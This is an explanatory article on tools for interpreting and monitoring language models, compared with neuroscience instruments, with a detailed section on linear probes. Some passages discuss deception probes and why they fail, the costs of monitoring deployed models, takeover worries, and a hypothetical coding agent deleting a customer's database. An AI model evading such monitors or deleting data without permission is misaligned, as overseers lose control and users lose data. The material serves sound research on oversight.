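# Narrow and whole-system tools for interpreting and monitoring neural networks

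## What an inspection tool reads, and how much of the network it covers

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies the numbers inside a neural network to explain, predict or check what the network does. Most of the work now concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. Training sets the billions of numbers in such a model automatically, and reading them directly explains almost nothing. Researchers have therefore built tools to inspect them. A narrow tool measures one or a few quantities chosen in advance, such as a score for deception. A whole-system tool aims to describe all of a layer, a computation or a model without a list of things to look for.

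Biology has had a similar contrast between narrow and wide instruments for decades. In *Exploratory Experiments*, the philosopher of science Franklin (2005) classes the thermometer as a narrow instrument, meaning one that yields one or a few measurements per trial, and the DNA microarray as a wide one. The older Northern blot can take more than a day to measure one kind of messenger RNA, the molecule that carries a gene's instructions. A microarray makes 25,000 equivalent measurements at once. To judge how much of a neural network a tool covers, we need to know something about what the network contains.

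### One pass through a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. Given a text, a transformer computes a score for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. This section uses Qwen3-8B, which anyone can download, as its example. Its developer, Qwen, lists 36 layers and 8.2 billion weights, which are numbers set by training that determine how strongly one part of the network affects another. The model's published configuration file lists a vector length of 4,096 numbers.

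Suppose the text is "The capital of France is". Software splits it into tokens and looks up a vector of 4,096 numbers for each. The vectors then pass through the 36 layers, each of which has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions, so the vector at "is" can receive information from the vector at "France". The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, processes the vector at each position separately, using simple units called neurons, of which Qwen3-8B has 12,288 per layer. After the last layer, a final set of weights converts the vector at "is" into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and "Paris" should score near the top. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the computation again. Each run from text to scores is called a forward pass. The numbers computed during it are called activations, and they change with the text while the weights stay the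 same.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the vector at each position as a shared channel, the residual stream. Each layer reads from this vector and adds to it rather than replacing it. At any depth, the residual stream is therefore the sum of the original token vector and everything that earlier layers have added, and a contribution stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

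The same paper points out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, rotate every weight matrix that touches it to match, and get a model with identical behaviour. There is therefore no special reason to expect any one of the stream's 4,096 numbers to mean something by itself. A single MLP neuron may have its own meaning, though, because the network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron.

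Anyone who has the weights can record all of these numbers and repeat the pass. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats it as the paradox of the field that researchers have complete knowledge of the network as arithmetic but no obvious way to use that knowledge to predict what the network will do.

### More features than numbers

A feature is a direction or unit in activation space that stands for a concept the network uses. If every feature had its own neuron, inspection would mostly mean labelling neurons. Superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons or dimensions, makes inspection harder, as an example with two numbers shows.

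Suppose a vector holds only two numbers, so that it is a point on a plane, but has to store five features, cat, law, France, poetry and code. Each feature gets an arrow of length 1, and the arrows are spaced 72 degrees apart in that order around a circle. Storing a feature means adding its arrow to the vector, and reading it back means projecting the vector onto that arrow. When only cat is active, the readings are 1.00 for cat, 0.31 for its neighbours law and code, and −0.81 for France and poetry. Subtracting 0.31 from each reading and setting negative results to zero leaves only cat above zero. When cat and France are both active, their arrows largely cancel because they point 144 degrees apart. The readings are then 0.19 for cat and for France, −0.50 for poetry and for code, and 0.62 for law, whose arrow lies between the two. The same filter now returns law, which is not active, and misses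 both cat and France.

The scheme is therefore worthwhile only if features are seldom active together. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the networks kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, meaning mostly zero, the networks stored extra ones in overlapping directions. Purely linear models, which lack the step that sets negative values to zero, never learned to do this.

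Large models appear to do the same thing on a much larger scale. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, note that a language model has to represent more than fifty thousand tokens in at most a few thousand dimensions, and they found strong superposition in all four families of open models they analysed. The overlaps can be much smaller than on a plane. When unit vectors greatly outnumber the dimensions *m*, the worst pair must overlap by at least about 1/√*m*. For 4,096 dimensions, that minimum is 1/64, or about 0.016, compared with 0.81 among the five arrows. Real features may overlap by much more than this minimum. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) presents evidence, from a fairly small set of features matched with human ratings, that related features overlap because they are related.

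As a result, a narrow tool's reading along one direction can rise because something else is active. Somebody also has to find the directions before a whole-system tool can list them.

Researchers now disagree about how badly all this muddles individual neurons. On October 15, 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire published an essay, "Neural Networks Are Already Clean", arguing that most neurons have one central meaning that earlier researchers, himself included, had missed. For example, a well-known neuron in an image model fires for both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and he thinks it detects V-shapes. *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, in IBTimes UK, gives his preliminary estimates for the language model Qwen3-32B. About 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive and negative sides, counted separately) have one main meaning, roughly 7% have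 two, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that in 2023 he had interpreted 1.7% of the neurons in the much older and smaller GPT-2 XL, and that he now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500. Zvi Mowshowitz, who collected reactions to the essay in *I Can See Everything*, warns that the 1.7% and the 90% are not comparable. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay's standard for a single meaning is too loose.

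Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, the residual stream may be as crowded as before. A neuron that fires on unrelated things is polysemantic, and *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity from superposition. Liu and colleagues describe crowding among the vectors for tokens, which don't require neurons.

### Layers, positions, concepts and inputs

Coverage is the share of layers, token positions, concepts and inputs that a tool examines. Layers and positions are easy to count. When Qwen3-8B processes a text of 1,000 tokens, the residual-stream vectors after every layer contain 36 × 1,000 × 4,096 = 147,456,000 numbers. The MLP neurons add about 442 million values, and the attention heads, 32 per layer, add about 577 million attention weights between pairs of positions. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a chosen property from a weighted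 sum of activations, typically works on one layer. It turns the 4,096 numbers at each position into one score, so it reports 1,000 scores for the whole text.

The probe misses less than the comparison of 147 million with 1,000 suggests. Each layer adds to a running sum, so the vector after layer 20 still contains much of what the vector after layer 19 contained, and one well-chosen layer can stand in for several neighbours. The more serious gap is in concepts. Each spot on a microarray is labelled with the name of a gene, but the 4,096 numbers have no labels. A complete recording of the residual stream covers every layer and position but does not, by itself, identify any concepts.

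A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a network's activations from a few entries in a long learned list of features, which serve as rough names for what the activations represent. It covers many concepts, but often in only one layer. The list cannot include a concept that the network fails to store, and *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) found that trained models of small width gave some features vectors of almost zero length, even though nothing distinguished those features from the rest. Even a full list can miss what features mean in combination. According to the Hindustan Times, Nanda worries that a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks.

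Inputs are the hardest to cover because nobody can run every text. An attribution graph, a map of which features influenced which others and the output, can span many layers and positions but holds for only one input. A probe reads only one property at one layer, but it can run on every conversation a company serves. It can still fail on some of them. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, a probe for cats is only as good as the contexts its builders collected, and may miss cats used as a metaphor if they thought only of pets.

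A network's weights are the same for every text, so in principle a tool can read them without anyone having to choose texts to run. Elhage and colleagues (2021) converted the weights of one-layer transformers directly into tables showing how an earlier token changes the odds of the next one. But those models had no MLP layers, on which the researchers had made much less progress.

### Questions fixed in advance and questions left open

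A tool's coverage does not depend on whether the investigator already has a claim to check. Hypothesis testing means checking a claim stated beforehand with a measurement that could show it false, and exploration means searching for patterns or causes that nobody specified.

Franklin illustrates the difference with two studies of how yeast cells regulate their genes as they prepare to divide. In 1981 Lynna Hereford's group had reason to suspect that the messenger RNA for histones, the proteins around which DNA winds, rose and fell over the cell cycle, and used Northern blots to check. In 1998 Paul Spellman's group used microarrays to measure nearly all the messenger RNA in the cell, making about 400,000 measurements, and then looked for cyclical genes. They found around 800, compared with about 100 found in two decades of targeted work.

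Franklin argues that narrow instruments suit hypothesis testing and wide ones suit exploration because these pairings are efficient. A scientist who has no hunch and can take only one measurement a day will mostly get null results, while one who monitors most of the system will probably see something change. Spellman's group still relied on general theory to decide that messenger RNA was worth measuring.

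If only efficiency links the two distinctions, they can vary independently, and with neural networks they do. An investigator can run a narrow probe for deception over a million stored conversations and read the hundred highest scorers without knowing what they will find. Another can record every layer to test a single prediction, such as that information about France reaches the last position before layer 20. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) makes a related distinction between finding roles for a network's components and finding the components that fill a given role.

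A tool built to answer a fixed question can answer only that question. A model can score low on a deception probe and still have another fault that nobody built a probe for. Open searches have a different problem, because among 147 million numbers some pattern will look striking by chance. Feest and Devezer (2025) discuss the rule that researchers may mine data for new hypotheses as long as they do not present those hypotheses as confirmed by the same data.

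Cammarata, in passages that Mowshowitz quotes, makes a bolder case for studying the whole network. He argues that this may be easier than understanding only the part one cares about, because each neuron explained constrains the explanations of the others, as in a crossword. "Deception" would then be a useful starting concept for something whose finer structure researchers can learn only by looking. He calls the strongest version of his view highly speculative, which seems right while the audit of language models is still preliminary.

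### One episode or every run

If a coding agent deletes a customer's database, an investigator with the transcript and the weights can rerun that episode, keep every activation, alter some of them and spend a week on it. Monitoring means running a tool on every transcript while the model is in use, which makes keeping every activation much harder. At two bytes per number, the residual stream of Qwen3-8B takes up about 295 kilobytes per token, so a service that handled a billion tokens a day would have to store 295 terabytes daily. For each token, a probe adds about 4,096 multiplications to the roughly seven billion in the forward pass and produces one number to store. False alarms also increase with volume. A tool that wrongly flags one transcript in a thousand causes little trouble in an investigation of ten, but it produces a thousand false flags a day when it monitors a million transcripts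 daily.

Monitoring therefore usually relies on tools that take little compute and check for something specified in advance. Text monitors, which are models that read another model's written reasoning, outputs or actions, can be an exception. They take far more compute than a probe, and their operators can instruct them to report anything odd. The table classifies each tool by its usual use, but investigators often use the tools in other ways.

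| Tool | What it does | Wide in | Narrow in | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Scores one chosen property from a weighted sum of activations | Positions, inputs | Layers, concepts | Fixed |
| Activation patching | Replaces an activation with its value from another run to see how the output changes | Layers and positions, if the investigator tries each in turn | Concepts, inputs | Usually fixed |
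| Sparse autoencoder | Rebuilds activations from a few entries in a learned list of features | Concepts, positions, inputs | Layers | Open |
| Attribution graph | Maps which features influenced which others and the output | Layers, positions, concepts | Inputs (one at a time) | Open |
| Readout in words | Turns an activation into words or a description | Concepts | Layers and positions (often one activation at a time) | Open, or fixed if the investigator asks something specific |
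| Anomaly score | Rates how far a pattern of activity departs from normal | Inputs, often layers | Concepts (one number, with no name for the cause) | Open as to cause |
| Text monitor | Flags problems in written reasoning, outputs or actions | Inputs, all visible text | Layers (it reads no activations) | Usually fixed |

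## What can be recorded in a network but not in a brain

Every tool in that table except the text monitor needs access to a network's activations, and several also require rerunning an input or changing a number partway through the computation. Neuroscientists can do very little of this to a brain. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic who studies the insides of neural networks, lists six advantages he has over a neuroscientist. He adds, as a bonus, that he never has to decide whether an experiment justifies an animal's suffering, though he says people should think about whether networks might one day deserve moral concern. Biologists have published much larger recordings since then, so some of the gaps have narrowed.

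### Every neuron, on any input

Olah's first advantage is that he can record every neuron's response to as many inputs as he likes, often millions. The recordings have no noise, and there is no synaptic fatigue. If he needs a different recording, he can go back to the same, unchanged neurons.

Biologists come closest to recording a whole brain in small, transparent animals. Benster's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* describes an experiment in which Nikita Vladimirov and colleagues imaged nearly all of the roughly 100,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish. Stripes moved beneath the fish as if a current were carrying it along, and it swam to hold its place. The microscope detects fluorescence that rises with the calcium in a cell, a slow and blurred sign that the neuron has fired. When Misha Ahrens and colleagues introduced this kind of whole-brain imaging in 2013, they captured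 more than 80% of the neurons, but each scan took about 1.3 seconds, whereas a neuron fires in about a millisecond.

A mouse brain is opaque and has about 70 million neurons. In 2025 the International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of neuroscience labs, published electrical recordings of 621,733 neurons in 279 brain areas, all made while mice performed the same decision task. The recordings came from 139 mice, an average of about 4,500 neurons per animal, or less than 0.01% of the neurons in each brain. The dataset therefore combines partial recordings from many mice and doesn't show the activity of the whole brain in any one of them.

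The MICrONS project, also published in 2025, instead studied a single cubic millimetre of one mouse's visual cortex. Its researchers recorded calcium signals from about 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos, then sliced the tissue and reconstructed more than 200,000 cells and about half a billion synapses from electron microscope images. Having both activity and wiring for the same cells is rare and valuable. The dataset lacks the rest of the brain, which is several hundred times larger, the activity of many cells within the sample, and the timing of individual spikes.

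### Questions that suited an electrode

For much of the twentieth century, a neuroscientist could record from only one cell, or a few, through a fine electrode. The neuroscientist had to choose a brain area and a set of stimuli beforehand, and the obvious question was what made that particular cell fire. The answer is usually a tuning curve, a plot of the cell's firing rate against some property of the stimulus, such as the angle of a line. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, observe that much of neuroscience still concerns the tuning of neurons and brain areas. They also say that clever experimental design often means finding a behaviour that engages only one kind of computation. This makes sense when few cells can be recorded, since a simple task gives the experimenter some idea of what those cells might be doing.

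An electrode in one region can show that cells there respond to an animal's choice, but not that cells nearly everywhere else do too. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) cites recordings from fruit flies in which sensory and motor variables appeared across almost the whole brain, and the International Brain Laboratory found movement-related activity almost everywhere in the brains of mice. Researchers could use electrodes to find out which area handled a function, and this probably made functions look more local than they are.

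Limits on recording do not fully explain why neuroscientists use narrow tools such as tuning curves. Jonas and Kording allow that tuning curves may suit brains better than computer chips, because brain areas seem more modular, though they suspect that this modularity may be partly an illusion. Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, writes that recording has advanced greatly over the past decade, but a theory linking neural computation to intelligent behaviour remains elusive. He thinks such theories have become even harder to reach as experimenters have moved from tightly controlled tasks to freely behaving animals. Interpretability researchers have never had a shortage of units to record, so scarcity does not explain why they use narrow tools.

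### Connections and their strengths

Olah's second advantage is that he has every connection in a network and its weight. He points out that even a finished connectome, a complete map of an animal's neural connections, would not show how strong each connection is or whether it excites or inhibits the next cell.

The roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, was the first animal with a published connectome. *The beginning of connectomics* (Emmons, 2015) credits John White and colleagues with publishing it in 1986, although *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* notes that a major gap remained in the nerve cord along the worm's belly. *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions* (Emmons, 2024) reports that biologists still don't know what many of the neurons do and have only incomplete accounts of the circuits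 behind the worm's behaviour.

To test how well the wiring predicts neurons' effects on each other, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) measured those effects directly in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*. They engineered worms whose neurons can be activated by purple light and fluoresce in response to calcium. In 113 awake but immobilised animals, they activated one neuron every 30 seconds and watched the others. The atlas includes 186 of the 188 neurons in the head and 23,433 pairs, about two thirds of those possible. Only 1,310 pairs, or 6%, passed a strict test for a reliable response.

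The researchers then simulated the same experiment from the connectome, using gene expression to estimate which connections excite and which inhibit. Pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones, but across all pairs the fit was so poor that R², which is 1 for perfect agreement, was below zero. Choosing the connections' strengths and signs to match the measurements improved the fit, but it was still poor.

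Part of the explanation is that worm neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells they share no synapse with. In mutant worms with a defect in this signalling, neural activity matched the wiring somewhat better. In a transformer, one neuron can affect another only through operations that appear in the model's code and weights. The atlas also has gaps, because the worms couldn't move, the genetic changes made them less active than normal, and the rest of the body was out of view.

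Dorkenwald and colleagues mapped a much larger brain, the fruit fly's, reconstructing 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses from electron microscope images of one adult female. Software predicted which transmitter each neuron uses, a clue to whether it excites or inhibits other neurons. The map covers chemical synapses but not electrical ones, and it includes no activity, since the fly was dead. The strength of a connection has to be estimated from the number of synapses between the two cells. When *A consensus cell type atlas from multiple connectomes* compared this brain with a partial map of another fly's, strong connections were mostly the same, but connection weights varied a surprising amount, both between the flies and within each one. One fly had almost twice as many cells as the other of the most common type in a structure that flies need for learning. Berg, Beckett and colleagues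 (2025), in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, have since added the complete central nervous system of a male.

So biologists now have the graph for two small animals, and Olah still has the advantage on strengths.

His third advantage is that many networks reuse the same weights in many places, which leaves fewer distinct neurons to study. An image model, for example, may apply copies of one edge detector all over a picture. Olah counts about 1,000 distinct neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, against about 150 million in the first visual area of the human cortex. He concludes that researchers can study every neuron in the network's early layers. This advantage has weakened since he wrote, because newer networks can have far more neurons. A transformer also reuses its weights, at every token position, so a longer text adds no new neurons. But spending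 ten minutes on each of the 442,368 MLP neurons in Qwen3-8B, a small model by current standards, would take one person about 37 years of full-time work.

### Changing a neuron and running it again

Neuroscientists can switch neurons on or off with light, a technique called optogenetics, which Olah calls a major advance. But it can be slow. In the worm experiments, researchers stimulated each worm once every 30 seconds for no more than 40 minutes, or at most 80 times. In an artificial network, a researcher can set any neuron to any value, rerun the input and repeat this thousands of times with nothing else changed. Activation patching is one such intervention.

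In one of Olah's examples, researchers removed neurons from an image generator, and trees and windows disappeared from its pictures. In another, researchers blinded a game-playing agent to one type of enemy while leaving its other skills intact. In a third, Nick Cammarata and colleagues went beyond switching parts off. They rewrote a large chunk of an image network by hand and spliced their version into the model. This example is the most impressive because a working substitute is good evidence that its makers understood the original.

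Researchers can also generate an image that strongly activates a chosen neuron. They start from random noise and adjust the pixels step by step to make the neuron fire more strongly. If a complete dog's head emerges, the neuron probably detects dog heads, and if only an eye emerges, it probably detects eyes. It is harder to tell these cases apart by collecting photographs that activate the neuron, because photographs of dogs usually show both. The method is harder to apply to language models because tokens, unlike pixels, can't be changed by small amounts.

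The last item on Olah's list is that everyone can study the same network. He and his colleagues all know that unit 447 in layer 4c of InceptionV1 detects cars, and anyone can check this. A neuroscientist who finds an interesting cell in a mouse soon loses it, because the probe has to come out or the animal dies. Worms are a partial exception, since biologists can identify the same neuron in different individuals, but Randi and colleagues found that one worm neuron's response to stimulation of another could vary in size, timing and sometimes sign, both between animals and between trials.

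### A complete recording of a microprocessor

The worm suggests that a wiring diagram may not explain much without activity. Nobody has a complete recording of both in any animal, so researchers can't yet tell whether the two together would be enough. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) proposed artificial networks as a test, since researchers know every connection, every neuron's activity and the network's whole training history. It also examined how few measurements would be enough. In one example, the connections of a simulated network of 5,000 neurons confine its activity to six dimensions, and a standard analysis recovers those dimensions from spontaneous activity. Recording everything in a system that simple is probably unnecessary.

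Jonas and Kording studied a system that engineers already understand, the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor that ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari game console. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope and built a simulation accurate enough to run games. The simulation gave them the state of all 3,510 transistors and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. Jonas and Kording ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall for ten seconds each, treated the games as three behaviours and analysed the chip as if it were a brain.

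They knew what a good answer would look like, because computer science students learn it. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and uses an arithmetic unit to combine numbers held in small stores called registers. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which consist of logic gates, each made of a few transistors.

They simulated brain lesions by disabling one transistor at a time, forcing it on, and checking whether each game still drew its first frame. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 each stopped two games, and 186 stopped exactly one. No transistor is specialised for Donkey Kong, though a neuroscientist might report that those stopping only that game were the Donkey Kong transistors. Each helps perform a simple operation, such as addition, that one game needed in order to start and another didn't. The lesion results for these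 three games would probably not generalise to a fourth.

Tuning curves were also misleading. When Jonas and Kording plotted each transistor's switching rate against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, a few transistors had strong tuning curves much like those of neurons. They show five of these transistors, and know from the chip's design that none is directly related to that pixel's brightness. They suspect the curves reflect differences between stages of the game.

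The wider analyses did somewhat better. One sorted the transistors around the registers by their connections and correctly grouped those that hold a stored value. Another averaged activity over regions of the chip, much as brain scans do, and found rhythms resembling brain waves, which were by-products of the computation. A third tested whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's. It correctly showed that registers influence the accumulator, the register that holds results, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Pairs of transistors were only weakly correlated, but larger groups switched together far more than independent transistors would, as neurons also do.

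Finally, they reduced the activity of the whole chip to six patterns over time. Some followed the clock that synchronizes the chip, and one closely followed the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. These signals are real and important, but a person who knew all of this would still not know that the chip contains an adder.

In Communications of the ACM, Michael Lewicki, who studies neural processing at Case Western Reserve University, replied that one group's failure to understand one chip is not comparable with a whole field developing specialised tools and theories over decades. But he agreed with the main point, that data is necessary but not sufficient. Astronomers, for example, had catalogued the motions of the planets long before Newton explained them. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) likewise concludes that the study lacked a prior theory of which structures perform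 which roles.

Benster's more practical objection is that Jonas and Kording broke parts of the chip but never stimulated them. An engineer could apply voltages to one transistor and learn what it does, then move up to a logic gate and an adder, and eventually describe the whole hierarchy. I expect this would work on a chip, but it depends on knowing where one module ends and the next begins. Benster concedes that nobody knows where these boundaries are in the brain, or whether the brain has such a hierarchy.

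Jonas and Kording give a similar account of what went wrong. The games used many of the chip's functions at once. If the processor had repeated a single arithmetic operation, the lesions would have been more informative, and if the investigators had known that processors contain adders, they could have looked for one. They think that once somebody had proposed the right structure, it would be fairly easy to test. A complete recording makes hypotheses easy to test, but it leaves most of the exploration to be done.

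The study also used no special programs to isolate one computation, because neuroscientists can't do that to an animal. Interpretability researchers can do something similar with a language model, such as feeding it a thousand addition problems that differ in one digit. The study therefore probably makes complete recording look less useful than it is for artificial networks. However, nobody designed the parts of a language model, so researchers have no textbook to consult about what to search for. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the field as pre-paradigmatic, with many intriguing results and little agreement on an overall framework.

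### Limits on the artificial side

The most obvious limit is size. The Transmitter's *Trading places* cites mathematical results showing that, in the worst case, the number of interventions needed to fully understand a circuit grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Removing every possible pair of MLP neurons from Qwen3-8B would take about 98 billion runs for a single input. The essay also warns that an intervention can lead researchers to attribute a behaviour to the wrong part of a network, as in the Donkey Kong transistor example. Superposition makes it harder to say what each measurement represents, though Ba says that biological neurons typically mix several concepts too.

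Olah's advantages are also available only to people who have the weights. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their strongest models private. An outsider can send text to one of these models and get text back, sometimes with the probabilities of a few likely tokens, but can't record an activation or remove a neuron. The outsider also has no direct way to check what the company's researchers report about the model's internals. In this respect a neuroscientist is better off, because she can at least put an electrode in a brain. The company may also retire the model, in which case the outsider loses access to it, much as a physiologist loses a cell.

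Independent researchers do most of their work on model internals using downloadable models, and have to argue that the results carry over to closed ones. Even a downloadable model can come without its training data. Qwen published the weights of Qwen3-8B but not the training text, so outsiders can't trace a behaviour back to the documents that produced it.

The last limit is small but affects anyone who wants to repeat a run exactly. Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds from left to right, it rounds back to 1.00 after each addition. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1.01. Servers process many users' requests in batches, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that batch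 size changes how the software splits up its sums. A prompt can therefore produce slightly different activations depending on how many other people are using the service. Thinking Machines Lab, in a post that Willison (2025) quotes, calls this the primary reason that nearly all language model services give varying outputs.

Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured how batch size and number format affect probes in three open models, including Qwen3-8B. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, changing the batch size typically moved the activations by about 1%. Khatri trained 768 probes to classify film reviews and spam messages, then compared each probe's classifications between runs that differed in batch size, number format or both. The share of classifications that changed was 0.076% when the probes were applied to the prompt, rising to 2.8% by the twentieth generated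 token.

Most of that increase came from differences in the generated text. When two candidate tokens are nearly tied, rounding can change which one is chosen, and the two runs then continue with different words. When the batch size changed in bfloat16, a quarter of the runs had diverged by the twentieth token. Across all the comparisons at that position, 12.9% of verdicts changed where the generated text had diverged, but only 0.15% where it had not. With 32-bit numbers and only the batch size varied, none of the 201,960 verdicts changed.

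These tests used small batches and fairly easy tasks. Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive, because they work on harder cases and must raise very few false alarms. Still, a 1% variation is small compared with that of a worm neuron, whose effect can change sign between trials. LMSYS offers software that keeps the order of addition fixed whatever the batch size. Without it, an investigator who wants to replay an incident should save the exact tokens and run the model over them, because the model may produce different tokens if it generates the answer again.

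## Linear probes: measuring one chosen property

The 768 classifiers that Khatri used to measure rounding error were ordinary linear probes. Interpreting a probe's score is harder than building the probe, which requires only a set of labelled texts, access to the model's activations and a standard statistical method.

### From labelled texts to a score

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a statement is false. She collects statements labelled true or false, runs each through the model and records the activations at one layer, usually the residual stream. She also has to pick a token position, often the last, or average over several. If h is the resulting vector, the probe computes

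p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here w holds one weight for each number in h, and w·h is the sum of the products. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−x), turns any number into one between 0 and 1, which serves as p, the probability that the statement is false. Logistic regression adjusts w and b to bring p close to 1 for the false statements and close to 0 for the true ones, usually with a penalty on large weights. Fitting the probe doesn't change the model itself. The researcher then scores statements she kept out of the training set.

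Suppose a model's activations hold only three numbers, and we train a probe on four texts. Falsehood in a text adds 2 to the first number, and formality adds 2 to the first and second. The third number is irrelevant. Suppose also that logistic regression gives w = (2, −2, 0) and b = 0.

| Training text | h | w·h + b | p | Difference-of-means score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, formal | (3, 2, 1) | 2 | 0.88 | 6 |
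| False, casual | (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 0.88 | 2 |
| True, formal | (1, 2, 0) | −2 | 0.12 | 2 |
| True, casual | (−1, 0, 1) | −2 | 0.12 | −2 |

A new text with activations (2, 0.5, 3) gets a score of 4 − 1 = 3, so p is 0.95 and the probe classifies it as false.

The last column comes from a simpler method that needs no fitting. The activations average (2, 1, 0.5) for false texts and (0, 1, 0.5) for true ones. Subtracting gives the direction (2, 0, 0), and a text's score is the dot product of its activation with that direction. This probe gives casual falsehoods and formal truths the same score. Its AUROC, the chance that a random false text outscores a random true one, is 0.875 if a tie counts as half, compared with 1 for logistic regression. But (2, 0, 0) is what falsehood adds to an activation in this model, whereas the −2 in the logistic weights only cancels out formality. This difference matters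 when researchers try to use a probe's direction to change a model's behaviour.

There is also a mathematical reason to prefer simple probes. If the residual stream is rotated, as Elhage and colleagues (2021) described, a linear probe gives identical scores once w is rotated to match. Lee and Kondor (2026) prove a more general result for the final layer in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*. Under standard assumptions, two models with the same outputs have final activations that differ only by an invertible linear map and a shift. The only probe families of limited size that stay the same under all such changes are polynomials up to some fixed degree, and linear probes are the simplest useful case.

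### Memorised words and control tasks

If a probe scores well on new texts, the property can be read from this layer on similar data. Even this conclusion needs some care, because a flexible enough probe can learn the task by itself.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to check whether a probe's accuracy could come from memorisation. They were testing whether ELMo, an early language model, represents parts of speech. For comparison, they made a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network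 scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Its extra flexibility improved part-of-speech accuracy by only 0.1 points but made it much better at memorising.

Probes did slightly better on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's small lead may only mean that probes can identify individual words more easily from it.

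*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to selectivity, arguing that knowing a language involves a lot of memorising, so it is odd to penalise a probe for memorising. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control-task accuracy dropped substantially on a model with random weights, so the control score depends on the representation as well as the probe. Selectivity is probably best treated as a warning sign. Most safety probes are now linear, so memorisation is less of a worry than it was, and the labels have become the bigger problem.

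### Labels that travel with something else

If the researcher in the four-text example had collected only formal falsehoods and casual truths, the difference of means would have been (3, 2, 1) − (−1, 0, 1) = (4, 2, 0). This direction separates the two training texts perfectly, scoring the formal falsehood 16 and the casual truth −4. But it scores the formal truth 8 and the casual falsehood 4, when the falsehood should score higher. Testing on held-back data would not have exposed this error, because those texts would also have been either formal falsehoods or casual truths.

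Real datasets have this problem too. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, found that the words alone predict the label in many public safety datasets, and that on some of them a probe scores almost perfectly after 32 examples. They built new datasets from minimal pairs, pairs of texts that differ only in the words that decide the label. For example, "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" is true, while the same sentence ending in "United States Marine Corps" is false. A request for a printer that can produce passable twenty pound notes is paired with a harmless request about stage money. When a word kept appearing on only one side of the harm pairs, they put it on the other side in later pairs.

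### Readable or used

A probe can detect a property that doesn't affect the model's answer, because information can stay in the residual stream whether or not a later layer uses it. To find out whether the model uses a direction, researchers have to remove it or add more of it.

Removing a direction means subtracting from each activation its component along w. In the example, (3, 2, 1) becomes (2.5, 2.5, 1), and all four texts score exactly 0 on the logistic probe after the removal. If the model's answers then change, something along that direction affected them, though it might have been formality. If they don't change, the model may be getting the same information elsewhere. In the example, the first two numbers of the altered activations add up to 5 and 1 for the false texts and 3 and −1 for the true ones, so the false text still has the higher sum in three of the four possible pairings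 of a false text with a true one.

Because a network may encode a property along several directions, researchers often train a probe, remove its direction, train another on what is left, and repeat. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to deceptive arguments and found about 20 directions that encoded deception in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 in a 14-billion-parameter one. When so many directions encode a property, removing one and seeing no effect is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the property. Activation patching avoids some of this difficulty because it replaces the whole activation.

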